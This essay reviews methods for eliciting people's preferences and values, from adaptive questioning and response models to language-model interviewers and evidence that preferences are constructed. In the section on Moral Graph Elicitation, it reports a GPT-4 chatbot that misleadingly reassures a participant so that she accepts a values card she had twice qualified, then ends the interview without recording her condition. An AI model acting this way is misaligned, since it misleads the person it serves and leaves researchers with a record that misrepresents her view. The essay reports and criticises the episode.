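Many programs still don't select questions in either of these ways. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews programs that search for designs meeting several objectives and have a person compare candidates along the way. Only two of the reviewed methods used active learning, choosing questions based on what was still uncertain. The others picked questions at random, showed a varied selection of candidates, or always asked about the current favourite.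 The last approach can leave the search stuck on a mediocre design, because the person never sees a better one that is very different.

Some newer programs choose questions to help predict what a person will say, rather than to help make a decision. *VISTA* (2026) selects survey questions so that a language model can adapt to a user's values. After each answer, it selects the remaining question that should reveal the most about how the user would answer a particular set of other questions, and it can stop sooner for some users than for others. Selecting questions this way avoids measuring values that don't affect the predictions, much as Chajewska's group avoided measuring utilities that didn't affect the treatment. But the predicted answers are also stated judgements, so predicting them better doesn't show that either set of answers reflects what the user would want after more thought.

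### When a wrong answer looks certain

The American job seeker's correct salary weight is 0.4, so the right answer to that question is "no". Suppose the person says "yes" anyway, perhaps in a hurry. The program then rules out every weight below 0.5, certifies that job A has zero regret, and stops, even though job B is better by 6 points, or $1,500 a year.

The program's arithmetic is correct, but it treats a mistaken answer as true. Asking more questions wouldn't help, because the program has already ruled out the true weight. The method Chajewska's group used for prenatal testing has the same weakness, since it also discards every possibility that conflicts with an answer.

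A response model allows for wrong answers. The simplest one might set the chance of a wrong answer at one in five. If the program begins with equal chances that w is above or below 0.5, a "yes" raises the chance that it is above to 80%. Recommending A still has an expected loss of 1.3 points, down from 3.3, so another question may be worthwhile. If the program asks again in other words and the person says "no", the two answers cancel out, whereas a program that treated both as certain would have ruled out every possible weight.

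Repeated questions help only if the errors are independent. Three "yes" answers in a row would raise the chance that w is above 0.5 to about 98%. But if the person has misread the commuting times as weekly totals, all three answers will contain the same mistake, and the program will still raise the probability after each one.

### The response model also affects what to ask

People are more likely to make mistakes when two options are close, and the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, assumes this. In Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the basic measure of what a comparison reveals is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of one of the two answers. This is highest when p is 50%, so a program with a good estimate of the person's preferences will keep asking about options between which the person is almost indifferent. Chajewska's group had considered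 it an advantage that their questions stayed far from the point of indifference.

Part of the disagreement comes from different aims, since a precise estimate of someone's preferences and a good decision don't always need the same information. A prediction of 50% can also mean two different things. Suppose a program thinks the job seeker is equally likely to have a salary weight of 0.3 or 0.7. It could ask about two jobs where a person with one weight would choose the first job 95% of the time, and a person with the other weight would choose the second job 95% of the time. It could also ask about two jobs so similar that anybody would choose at random. The program predicts 50% in both cases, but the first question provides about 0.71 bits of information (a fair coin toss provides one bit) and the second provides none. A more refined method in the Stanford course therefore looks for questions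 where the program is uncertain but the person can answer clearly.

According to the course, well-chosen comparisons can cut the cost of collecting human feedback by 80%, and for language models the gains are largest when the budget covers fewer than 10,000 comparisons. These savings make the method attractive for training reward models. But with fewer answers, each one has more influence, so a wrong assumption about how people answer could do more damage.

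Some people don't answer at all. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) adjusts the expected information from a question for the chance that someone will respond. It estimates that chance from earlier response rates for questions with the same number of options. A question with two options may then be a better choice than a more informative one with ten. This accounts for missing answers when choosing questions, but people who skip a question may also have different preferences from those who answer it.

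Response models can also describe what a person pays attention to. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows someone two possible movements and asks which is better. For each question, the model gives every feature of the movements a number for how strongly it affects the answer, and zero means the person ignored it. A similar model could represent the answers of the British job seeker, whose sick mother influenced the answer to the question that named job B but not the answer to the more general one.

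It would still need someone to list closeness to the mother as a feature. The robot also sets its attention numbers before asking the question, so they are assumptions about what the person will notice. If the person notices something else, the robot may learn the wrong preference from a sincere answer.

### Learning from inconsistent decisions

A program that learns from observed decisions instead of asking questions also needs a response model. *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing* (Hansen, Lok and Poulsen, 2005), a student project at Aalborg University, describes the basic method. It assumes that people try to maximise expected utility and that the probabilities involved are known. Under these assumptions, the chosen action must have at least as much expected utility as each alternative, so every observed decision gives inequalities. The program then looks for a utility function that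 satisfies all of them.

Someone who takes job A one month and job B the next must then value the two equally. Hansen and colleagues add another possibility, that the person changed in between.

Nielsen and Jensen allow for a third explanation, which is that people sometimes deviate at random from their preferences. If someone chooses job A seven times out of ten, Nielsen and Jensen's approach can treat A as the better job for that person and the other three choices as slips. One of their two algorithms learns from a whole collection of decisions at once. The other adapts as decisions come in, which suits people whose preferences change over time. In their experiments, both algorithms approached the true utility function after very few observations. Measuring this required knowing the true function, so they presumably simulated the decision makers. The result is good evidence that the algorithms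 work when errors are random, but it doesn't show how often people's errors are random.

Seven choices of A followed by three of B could mean that the person steadily prefers A and slipped three times, or that they changed their mind after the seventh choice. If slips are random and preferences are constant, this order is as likely as any other order of seven As and three Bs. An adaptive algorithm needs a rule for how quickly to treat new choices as a change of preference. If it reacts too fast, it will follow random slips, and if it reacts too slowly, it will keep recommending what the person used to want.

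### Behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a program can't separate a person's preferences from their typical errors using behaviour alone, however much of it the program observes.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person with a reward function, which rates each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Even with complete data on what the person would do in every situation, a program can explain the behaviour with any reward function by pairing it with a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

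If the person could have any reward function, then whatever the program does on their behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Suppose someone always takes the better-paid job with the longer commute. Three of the simplest explanations are absurd:

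| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores what they want |
| To avoid doing exactly what they do | By always picking the worst action |

A computer can generate each of these explanations from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. A believable explanation takes longer to describe. For example, if the explanation is that the person wants more time at home but underestimates how tiring the journey will be, it has to specify how large this error is in different situations. Even a believable explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse.

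The proof covers the absurd explanations and the opposites, though simplicity depends somewhat on the programming language. The claim that believable explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human biases are complicated, and with the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for separating wants from mistakes. But the opposites alone show that a preference for simple explanations can't separate the two.

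### Two explanations for the same answers

Asking people about their preferences leaves a similar gap. Suppose the American job seeker says that a $10,000 raise is worth 40 minutes of commuting, and every other answer also implies $250 a minute. At least two combinations of values and errors fit:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of a minute of daily travel | $250 | $125 |
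| How the person reads "40 minutes" | 40 minutes a day | 40 minutes each way, or 80 a day |
| Stated value of "40 minutes" | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Better job | B, by $1,500 | A, by $2,250 |

More questions about pay and commuting times won't distinguish these explanations, because the person will misread each one in the same way. An adaptive program might finish quickly, with little uncertainty in its estimate and no contradictions in the answers. An analyst could find out by asking how the person understood the times, and so could a program whose designer had foreseen the confusion.

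Other cases are harder. Suppose the job seeker values a minute at $250 for a month after being stuck on a train for two hours, and at $125 the rest of the time. The delay may have reminded them how unpleasant commuting can be, or it may have led them to exaggerate a rare event. Both explanations can predict the same answers, but they differ in which answers count as the job seeker's values.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

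Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that they often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a few would be enough for a program to infer the rest.

Psychology could supply some of the assumptions about how people err. Evans and colleagues modeled particular biases, such as looking only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, and inferred people's preferences and biases together. Suppose someone resolves every spring to find a job closer to home, then renews the old contract every autumn because applying for jobs is a nuisance. After ten renewals, a program that allows only for random errors will infer that the person doesn't mind the commute.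 A program that allows for impatience can infer that the person does mind, but it must assume that the spring plan reflects the real preference and the autumn decision is a mistake.

*Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a survey of responses to the impossibility result, includes the option of looking at the structure of the planner itself, which for humans means looking inside the brain. This would provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. It could show, for instance, that a renewal came from habit, not from comparing jobs, although someone would still have to decide that choices made from habit count for less.

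Another option is to learn from decisions that reveal more about people's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* uses the example of deciding whether to convict a defendant. When jurors are uncertain about guilt, their decisions reveal how they weigh convicting an innocent person against acquitting a guilty one. A juror who convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 90% is treating the first error as nine times as bad as the second. If jurors always knew who was guilty, they could avoid both errors, and nobody could tell how they compared them.

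That calculation requires the juror's own estimate of the probability. If the juror thinks the chance of guilt is 90% but the evidence supports only 75%, an observer who relies on the evidence will wrongly infer a ratio of three to one. Combining verdicts with other data, such as an interview about wrongful convictions, can expose such errors because the two may give different ratios. When they conflict, the program still needs a basis for giving one more weight than the other.

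The most direct approach is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which were mistakes, as the analyst did with the British job seeker. This works well when people misread a question or forgot a fact, and it lets them decide for themselves what counts as a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such verdicts are stable enough to solve the whole problem. They cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers don't fit any utility function. Participants disagreed about what a rational person would choose, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. A program that asks people to identify their own mistakes therefore needs a response model for those answers too, and the model must account for how much the program's explanation of the conflict influenced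 them.

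## Language models as interviewers

Adaptive programs choose among questions that their designers anticipated. If nobody has listed closeness to a sick mother as an attribute, such a program can't discover that it matters from answers about pay and travel. A language model could start by asking the British job seeker what would make one job better than another, and base its next questions on the answer. If the answer was "I want to be near my family", it could ask whether that meant regular visits or being able to get there in an emergency. If the job seeker didn't know whether "90 minutes" meant each way, it could rephrase the question.

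MAUD also let people describe their options in their own words, but it used those words only as labels, so Frances had to say which of her scales meant the same thing. A language model can usually recognize that "more exciting" and "lots of action" are close in meaning.

Researchers have tested three language-model interviewers that work without an analyst once the researchers have chosen the topic. The tests measured different outcomes, so their results can't be compared directly.

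### Predicting judgements from a five-minute interview

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It works as follows:

1. The researchers give the language model GPT-4 a topic, such as when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, along with any questions and answers so far.
2. GPT-4 writes the next question. In one version it invents a case for the person to judge, in another it asks a yes-or-no question, and in a third it asks an open question.
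3. After five minutes the interview stops, and the person judges a set of new cases.
4. GPT-4 reads the transcript and gives a probability that the person said yes to each case.

The outcome is therefore how well GPT-4 predicts a person's yes-or-no answers. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when the person says no. The main measure is how far the interview raises this score above GPT-4's score with no information about the person. Methods that raise the score sooner also do better on this measure.

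Unlike the program for prenatal testing, GATE does not calculate the value of information. Its instructions tell GPT-4 to ask the most informative question and leave the choice of question to the model.

The experiment had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of method and topic. The bread question had 28 test cases. The other topics were which of 16 online articles a person would like to read and which of 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions, and for the articles, others labelled examples from a large collection of news stories.

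Open questions did significantly better than the written paragraphs for articles and email addresses, and better than the labelled examples for articles. On the bread question they did about as well as the paragraphs. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) pooled all the versions of GATE and found that they beat written paragraphs in 7 of 10 comparisons, or 6 of 10 when counting only the score at the end of the five minutes.

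The gains were clearest for reading tastes and beliefs about a technical format. The interview had no clear advantage on the bread question, which came closest to what decision analysts mean by values. Part of the advantage on the other tasks was speed. Differences between methods were less often significant at the end of the five minutes, and Li and colleagues concluded that GATE improves quickly and then levels off.

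The experiment does show why an interviewer might help. People seem to overestimate how fully they have described what they want. Participants who described their article preferences in a paragraph rated how well it covered them at 5.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered this to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For the bread question, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". Participants also generally found the interviews less mentally demanding than writing, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no.

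### How these interviews failed

Li and colleagues first let people converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the person's latest remark and lost track of the task. They then restricted the model to one type of question and told participants not to ask it anything, because it couldn't reply. In the published experiments, the model could therefore follow up on answers but couldn't clear up misunderstandings.

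They also tested Mixtral, an openly available model whose predictions were about as accurate as GPT-4's but which tended to get stuck on one subject. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about little else for more than ten turns, long after an analyst would have noticed the participant's boredom. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked about articles on how running could build resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario or a real emergency, and the participant had to say no again.

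A third failure came from reading too much into an answer. GPT-4 asked whether an email address should contain at least one period after the @ symbol, and a participant said no. A newer model, GPT-4o, read the finished transcript and predicted that the participant would reject "user@domain.edu", but the participant accepted it. Li and colleagues call the participant's first answer noisy. The two answers are consistent, though, because saying that a period isn't required doesn't rule one out, so the mistake may have been GPT-4o's. One more question would have settled what the participant meant, but GPT-4o had no chance to ask it.

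Most of these tests used models from 2023, and later models may stay on topic better. But a more capable model could still misread a short answer and make a confident prediction from it.

### From a slogan to a written value

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents Moral Graph Elicitation, a method meant to describe people's values in a form that developers could use to train a language model. It starts with an interview. Each participant chooses one of three questions that someone might put to ChatGPT: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and one about what weapons the January 6th rioters used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asks what ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

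The chatbot looks for values, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as sets of things a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding anything that matters only as a means. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second counts as a value under this definition.

Participants often begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot can then ask what good the rule protects, when they last made that kind of choice, or whom they admire for choosing well. It writes the result on a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant can ask for changes. If the card closely matches an existing one, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits.

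The trial had 500 participants, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, and 97% of them arrived at a card. The whole process took a median of 15 minutes, compared with the 90 minutes or more that the Norwegian health researchers set aside for each interview, though the two kinds of interview produce very different things.

At this stage, the trial measured participants' satisfaction. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. People whose first message sounded ideological were no less likely than others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. In two further studies of 300 people each, Klingefjord and colleagues compared the interview with an online system in which participants write short statements and vote on them. The interview scored higher on every relevant survey question. But Kimbrough and Weber's experiment had already shown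 that acceptance depends partly on a program's design, and the trial did not test whether a card could predict what its owner would say about a new case.

One published transcript shows that a language model can draw a personal story out of someone who starts with a slogan, which no earlier program could have done. It also shows how a satisfied participant can end up with a poor record. A woman began by writing that abortion was murder, that life was sacred to God, and that the girl shouldn't do it. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and thinking mostly of herself. She said she had since changed her mind as her faith matured.

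The card that followed, "Religious Adherence", said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It didn't mention the sanctity of life, although she had raised it in her first message and it is a value in its own right. She agreed with the card provided it applied only to Christians, because encouraging people of other faiths would violate her own faith.

The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everybody. She objected again, starting with "As I stated". The chatbot then asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians". It thanked her and ended the interview without adding the condition.

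The reassurance was misleading, because the project was meant to build a shared guide for training a model. An analyst who said the same to a client would have gotten the client to agree to something they had twice rejected. One transcript can't show how often this happened, but the survey would probably have missed it, because a participant who believed the reassurance could reasonably feel well represented.

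### Voting on which value is wiser

The second stage combines the cards. Participants judge whether one value is wiser than another in a particular context. Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the old one, either because the new value makes clear what really mattered or because it balances the old value with other concerns. They chose this method over simply picking the most popular values, which would ignore what people learn as they face new situations.

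GPT-4 explains the comparison with a story about a person who moves from one value to the other. In one story, the narrator believes in discipline but feels exhausted and uninspired. A conversation about astronomy leads to hours of eager reading, and the narrator realises that curiosity had been the better route to achievement. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person became wiser.

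The process links two values when a majority of participants judge one wiser than the other. In this trial, the resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. A ranking method first developed for web pages then finds the leading values for each context. If some participants judge value A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, D gets some credit from both judgements.

Klingefjord and colleagues hoped that this would bring out the knowledge of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the conversations, the participant had had an abortion or considered one, and the value these participants expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose towards the top of the ranking but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is encouraging, but it is only one value on one question.

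This stage measures endorsement. Participants in the trial saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These claims differ, because someone may accept that a vote was fair and still prefer the value that lost.

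Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that prompted them. Participants chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. It could also mean that many cards were general enough to suit almost any question, which is the fault the researchers find in the short lists of principles some developers use.

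### A reward model for one person

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a method that uses a conversation to build a reward model for a single user. In the first study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for a character in a simple computer world with four orchards. The character gains by picking apples, and three other characters own the neighbouring orchards.

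The program first groups more than 1,000 recordings of the character's behaviour and shows the user one from each group, so that the examples vary. The user says in one to three sentences whether the character acted respectfully and why. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then suggests what the user's answers seem to depend on, for example whether the character stays in its own orchard. It also offers alternatives, such as whether the character picks up rubbish or steals apples. The user can correct the suggestion, adopt one of the alternatives and explain the first recordings again.

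The program then applies what it has learned to new recordings. For each one, it compares the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful", then asks the user about the recording for which they are closest. The finished reward model is a language model with the user's explanations in its instructions. It scores each new recording 1 or 0, and these scores could later be used to train the character.

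The researchers again measured how well the models predicted participants' judgements. After the conversation, which took 16 minutes on average, each participant judged 50 recordings, and 20 of these judgements served as the test. The measure was balanced accuracy, which counts the two kinds of answer equally, so always giving the more common answer scores 50%. The personal reward models scored 68%. A version that used only the first set of explanations scored 59%, as did conventional neural networks trained on 30 judgements from the same person.

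Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps. They may be right, but the full system also had the user's answers about the recordings where its predictions were least certain. Those extra examples could account for some of the nine-point gain. Giving both versions the same examples would separate the two effects.

The study gives better evidence that people mean different things by the same word. Participants used 12 features in total to decide what was respectful. One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair used exactly the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's pooled judgements scored 48%, which is no better than chance. One annotator's judgement that a character was "respectful" is therefore weak evidence of what another user would want from it.

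In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve in accidents where either choice would harm someone. The study again tested whether the system could predict their decisions. All 30 participants in the two studies came from one institution, and most were young adults.

| System | Participants | What the interview produces | Outcome measured | Main result |
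|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative active task elicitation | 388 | A transcript for predicting judgements | Prediction | Better than written paragraphs on two topics, about equal on the moral one |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 | A written value and votes on which values are wiser | Satisfaction and endorsement | 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value's position fair |
| Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment | 21 and 9 | A reward model for one person | Prediction | 68% balanced accuracy in the first study, against 59% with only the first explanations |

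### Words, numbers and health insurance

None of these systems produces a swing weight or a utility function. They mostly give results in words, which can be too coarse for a close decision. The British job seeker might say, "Pay matters rather more to me than travel." That fits both a salary weight of 0.6, which favours job B, and a weight of 0.7, which favours job A.

Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) ran into a similar difficulty in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*. They tested whether programs could choose insurance plans on behalf of three invented people with different risk tolerances, on a scale from 0 to 1. Alex avoids all risk (0), Brie accepts a moderate amount (0.5), and Chad is very willing to take risks (1). Each of the 1,000 test problems described a situation and offered four plans.

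The older method uses case-based reasoning, solving a new problem by finding similar ones with known answers. It had 5,000 training problems. For each plan, it estimated the risk tolerance of someone who would choose it, then picked the plan whose estimate was closest to the target. The language models had no training examples, only a description of the person in words. They answered each problem five times as that person and five times as the other two people, and each answer in the second set counted as a vote against the plan chosen.

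Overall accuracy was 0.892 for both the older method and GPT-4, and 0.895 for GPT-5, a difference of about nine of the 3,000 decisions. All three were nearly perfect for Alex. The language models were also nearly perfect for Chad but did worse for Brie, for whom the older method was more accurate.

Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using words that also describe the extremes. The voting rule may have contributed. Suppose GPT-4 answers as Brie and picks plan B three times and plan C twice. If it then picks B three times and A twice when answering as Alex and Chad, B's votes cancel out and C wins, although B was Brie's usual choice. Someone with moderate risk tolerance is likely to share choices with people on both sides, so this could happen to Brie more often than to the others.

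The researchers supplied each person's risk tolerance instead of interviewing anyone, so the experiment tested how well a program applies a known preference. The experiment suggests one practical division of work, in which a language model talks to the person and a conventional model handles the numbers, but it didn't test that arrangement.

### Comparisons with human interviewers

No trial appears to have compared a language model with a trained decision analyst. Such a trial would randomly assign similar people to one or the other and compare the values each recovered. The three systems above were tested against written paragraphs, labelled examples, online voting and simpler programs. A system can outperform all of those and still do worse than a competent analyst.

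Jabarian and Henkel's randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers is about job interviews, so it doesn't fill this gap. A job interview tests whether the applicant suits the employer. The applicant is trying to make a good impression, and the employer can later see who stays in the job. A decision analyst has to find out what the client wants, and no later event shows whether the answer was right.

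### Whether the interviewer changes the answer

An interviewer that makes suggestions may help people remember what matters to them, or may give them ideas they wouldn't otherwise have had. If a language model asked the job seeker, "Do you have relatives who depend on you?", he or she might mention the sick mother sooner. The question might also lead someone with healthy parents to give living near them more weight than they would in practice.

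Li and colleagues checked whether being interviewed had shifted people's preferences. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes among those who had been interviewed and those who had written a paragraph. The shares were generally close, and they concluded that the interviews hadn't shifted people's preferences.

This is useful evidence against a large shift in one direction, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. The bread question had 30 people in one group and 91 in the other, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points on a single case. The shares could also stay the same even if the interview changed many people's minds, making some stricter and others more lenient. There was no reason for GPT-4 to favour either side, so the result may not apply to an interviewer that proposes answers.

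Blair and colleagues' system itself suggests features, such as picking up rubbish, and the participants judge the test recordings afterwards. If a suggestion changes what somebody means by "respectful", the change will affect both the explanations in the reward model and the judgements used to test it. The system could then predict the person more accurately because it had influenced them. High predictive accuracy is therefore not evidence that an interviewer did not change a person's values.

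The risk is greater in Moral Graph Elicitation, where GPT-4 writes each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the votes and that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway people. Their example could easily be reversed, with a narrator who moves from one interest to another, finishes nothing, and learns that curiosity leads nowhere without discipline.

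Researchers could measure the effect directly by randomly varying what the interviewer says. Half the participants could read the story in which curiosity replaces discipline, and the other half could read the story in which discipline replaces curiosity. If most people in both groups said the narrator had become wiser, the votes would mainly reflect GPT-4's storytelling. Researchers could test Blair and colleagues' system the same way, by having the program suggest rubbish to some users and stolen apples to others before all of them judge the same recordings.

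## Whether people hold a value before they are asked

If a suggestion or a story can change people's answers, they may not have had a settled answer to begin with. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this doubt in the title of his 1991 paper on eliciting values, which includes the question "Is There Anything in There?" He described a range of positions that researchers take on this question, often implicitly.

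### From ready answers to basic values

At one end of Fischhoff's range is the view that people already have an answer to almost any question about what they want, even if they have never put it into words. He called such answers articulated values. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a reprinted essay, calls this view an "article of faith" among people who study values, under which elicitation procedures are "neutral tools". An interviewer who holds this view should ask clearly, write down the answer and otherwise keep quiet, because any help might distort an opinion that was already complete.

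At the other end is the view that people have only basic values, such as wanting to be fair or to have time for their family, and must work out everything else when asked. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) argue that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people construct specific preferences from more basic values and look for cues, including the wording of the question. On this view, the interviewer has to explain consequences, suggest more than one way of looking at the problem and allow time, since a quick answer may reflect whichever basic value the question brought to mind.

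Fischhoff also described positions in between, where people have stable views of moderate complexity. The British job seeker may be sure that an extra hour of travel is worth several thousand pounds a year, but not whether the figure is closer to £7,500 or £10,000. An interviewer can then start from what the person is sure of and help them work out the rest.

An interviewer who tries to help someone form an opinion they already hold wastes time and may talk them out of it. If the person has no opinion but the interviewer expects a ready answer, the interviewer will still get a number, and it will look like any other. According to *Measuring Labile Values*, an elicitor can induce random errors, systematic errors or judgements that are too extreme. Fischhoff expected people to have articulated values mostly on familiar matters, where trial and error had given them a chance to settle their views,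 so someone may know what a quieter flat is worth to them but have no idea what a wetland is worth.

In psychology, a constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, influenced by how the question is asked. It draws on things the person cares about, unlike a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

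The best-known evidence for construction comes from experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. They used pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in several such pairs. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

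Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same preference reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding, which contradicted their field's theory of choice. They tested explanations such as a lack of real incentives, but the reversals persisted.

A common explanation is that people asked to price a bet start from the amount they could win, which, like the price, is in dollars, and adjust too little for the chance of losing. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to the chance of winning. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, calls such results violations of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking of the options. He asks in what sense preferences exist if the ranking depends on how people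 are asked.

For most of these students, a program that learns from choices would rank the safer bet first, while one that learns from prices would rank the riskier bet first. A response model that allows only for random errors can't explain this difference, and with more answers each program would assign a higher probability to its own ranking. A better response model could predict both choices and prices by describing them separately. But it would contain two sets of weights for the same person, and somebody would have to decide which set to act on.

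### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

An analyst or a program can detect preference reversals because the answers contradict each other. But Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported in 2003 that people's answers can depend on an irrelevant number and still be consistent with one another.

In one experiment, 55 business students saw six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated the most they would pay, under rules that meant they might really have to buy. Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than those below it. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth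 with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

The researchers found a similar pattern with unpleasant noises, which have no market price. People who first considered hearing a noise for 50 cents later demanded about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who first considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer. Ariely and his co-authors called this "coherent arbitrariness".

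The size of the effect is in doubt. In 2012 Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the experiment and found only very weak effects with everyday products and none with gambles. A later repeat of the noise experiment also found a smaller effect than the original. An arbitrary first number may have little influence on what people will pay for things they often buy, and more on their answers to unfamiliar questions like those in a preference interview.

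Even a moderate effect could change a recommendation without being detectable in the answers. Suppose someone is choosing between the two British jobs, where job A pays £8,000 more than job B but requires an extra hour of travel a day. To find out how much extra pay would make up for a longer commute, a program first asks either "Would £2,000 make up for an extra hour?" or the same question with £12,000.

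| Pay needed for | After starting at £2,000 | After starting at £12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 more minutes a day | £1,500 | £2,500 |
| 30 more minutes a day | £3,000 | £5,000 |
| 60 more minutes a day | £6,000 | £10,000 |
| Better job | A, by £2,000 | B, by £2,000 |

Neither set of answers contains a contradiction. If the program held back the 30-minute answer and predicted it from the other two, it would be exactly right in both cases. More questions about travel wouldn't help, because the person would make the new answers fit the earlier ones. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but consistent answers may show only that the person remembered their earlier answers and calculated the rest to match.

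For the same reason, a reward model can predict held-back judgements well even if one influence distorted them all. Ordinary comparisons avoid the problem of a misleading price because nobody names an amount, but the payment judgements that Whitfill and Slocum collected are more exposed to it. They divide each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts, which would correct for a first number that raised them all by the same percentage, but not for one that affected some kinds of improvement more than others.

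### What experience and reflection can do

People become less susceptible to some of these effects with experience. In 2003 the economist John List gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two souvenirs of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. If people had stable preferences and swapping was easy, about half should have accepted. Only about 23% of ordinary visitors did, which suggests that they valued an object more because they had just been given it. About 45% of professional dealers accepted. Dealers may have differed from other visitors to begin with, but the result fits the idea that repeated trading helps people settle what things are worth to them.

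Practice can also reduce preference reversals. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with participants who preferred the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. They sold a participant the riskier bet at the participant's high price, exchanged it for the safer bet, and bought that one back at the participant's lower price. This left the participant with no bet and less money. After a few rounds, the reversals largely stopped.

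Such losses give people a strong reason to make their prices agree with their choices, but they don't show which of the two was right. Some economists think that experience helps people discover preferences they had all along, but it could equally help them form a preference and stick to it.

For a person who has to decide, whether a preference existed before the question was asked may matter less than whether it is a good one to act on. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, discuss surveys that ask the public what they would pay to protect wetlands, groundwater or wildlife. Critics had objected that the questionnaires left out important information and measured intentions instead of behaviour. Gregory and colleagues concluded that survey designers should act less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, who help to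 build a value that people can defend. They wanted to use decision analysis to do this.

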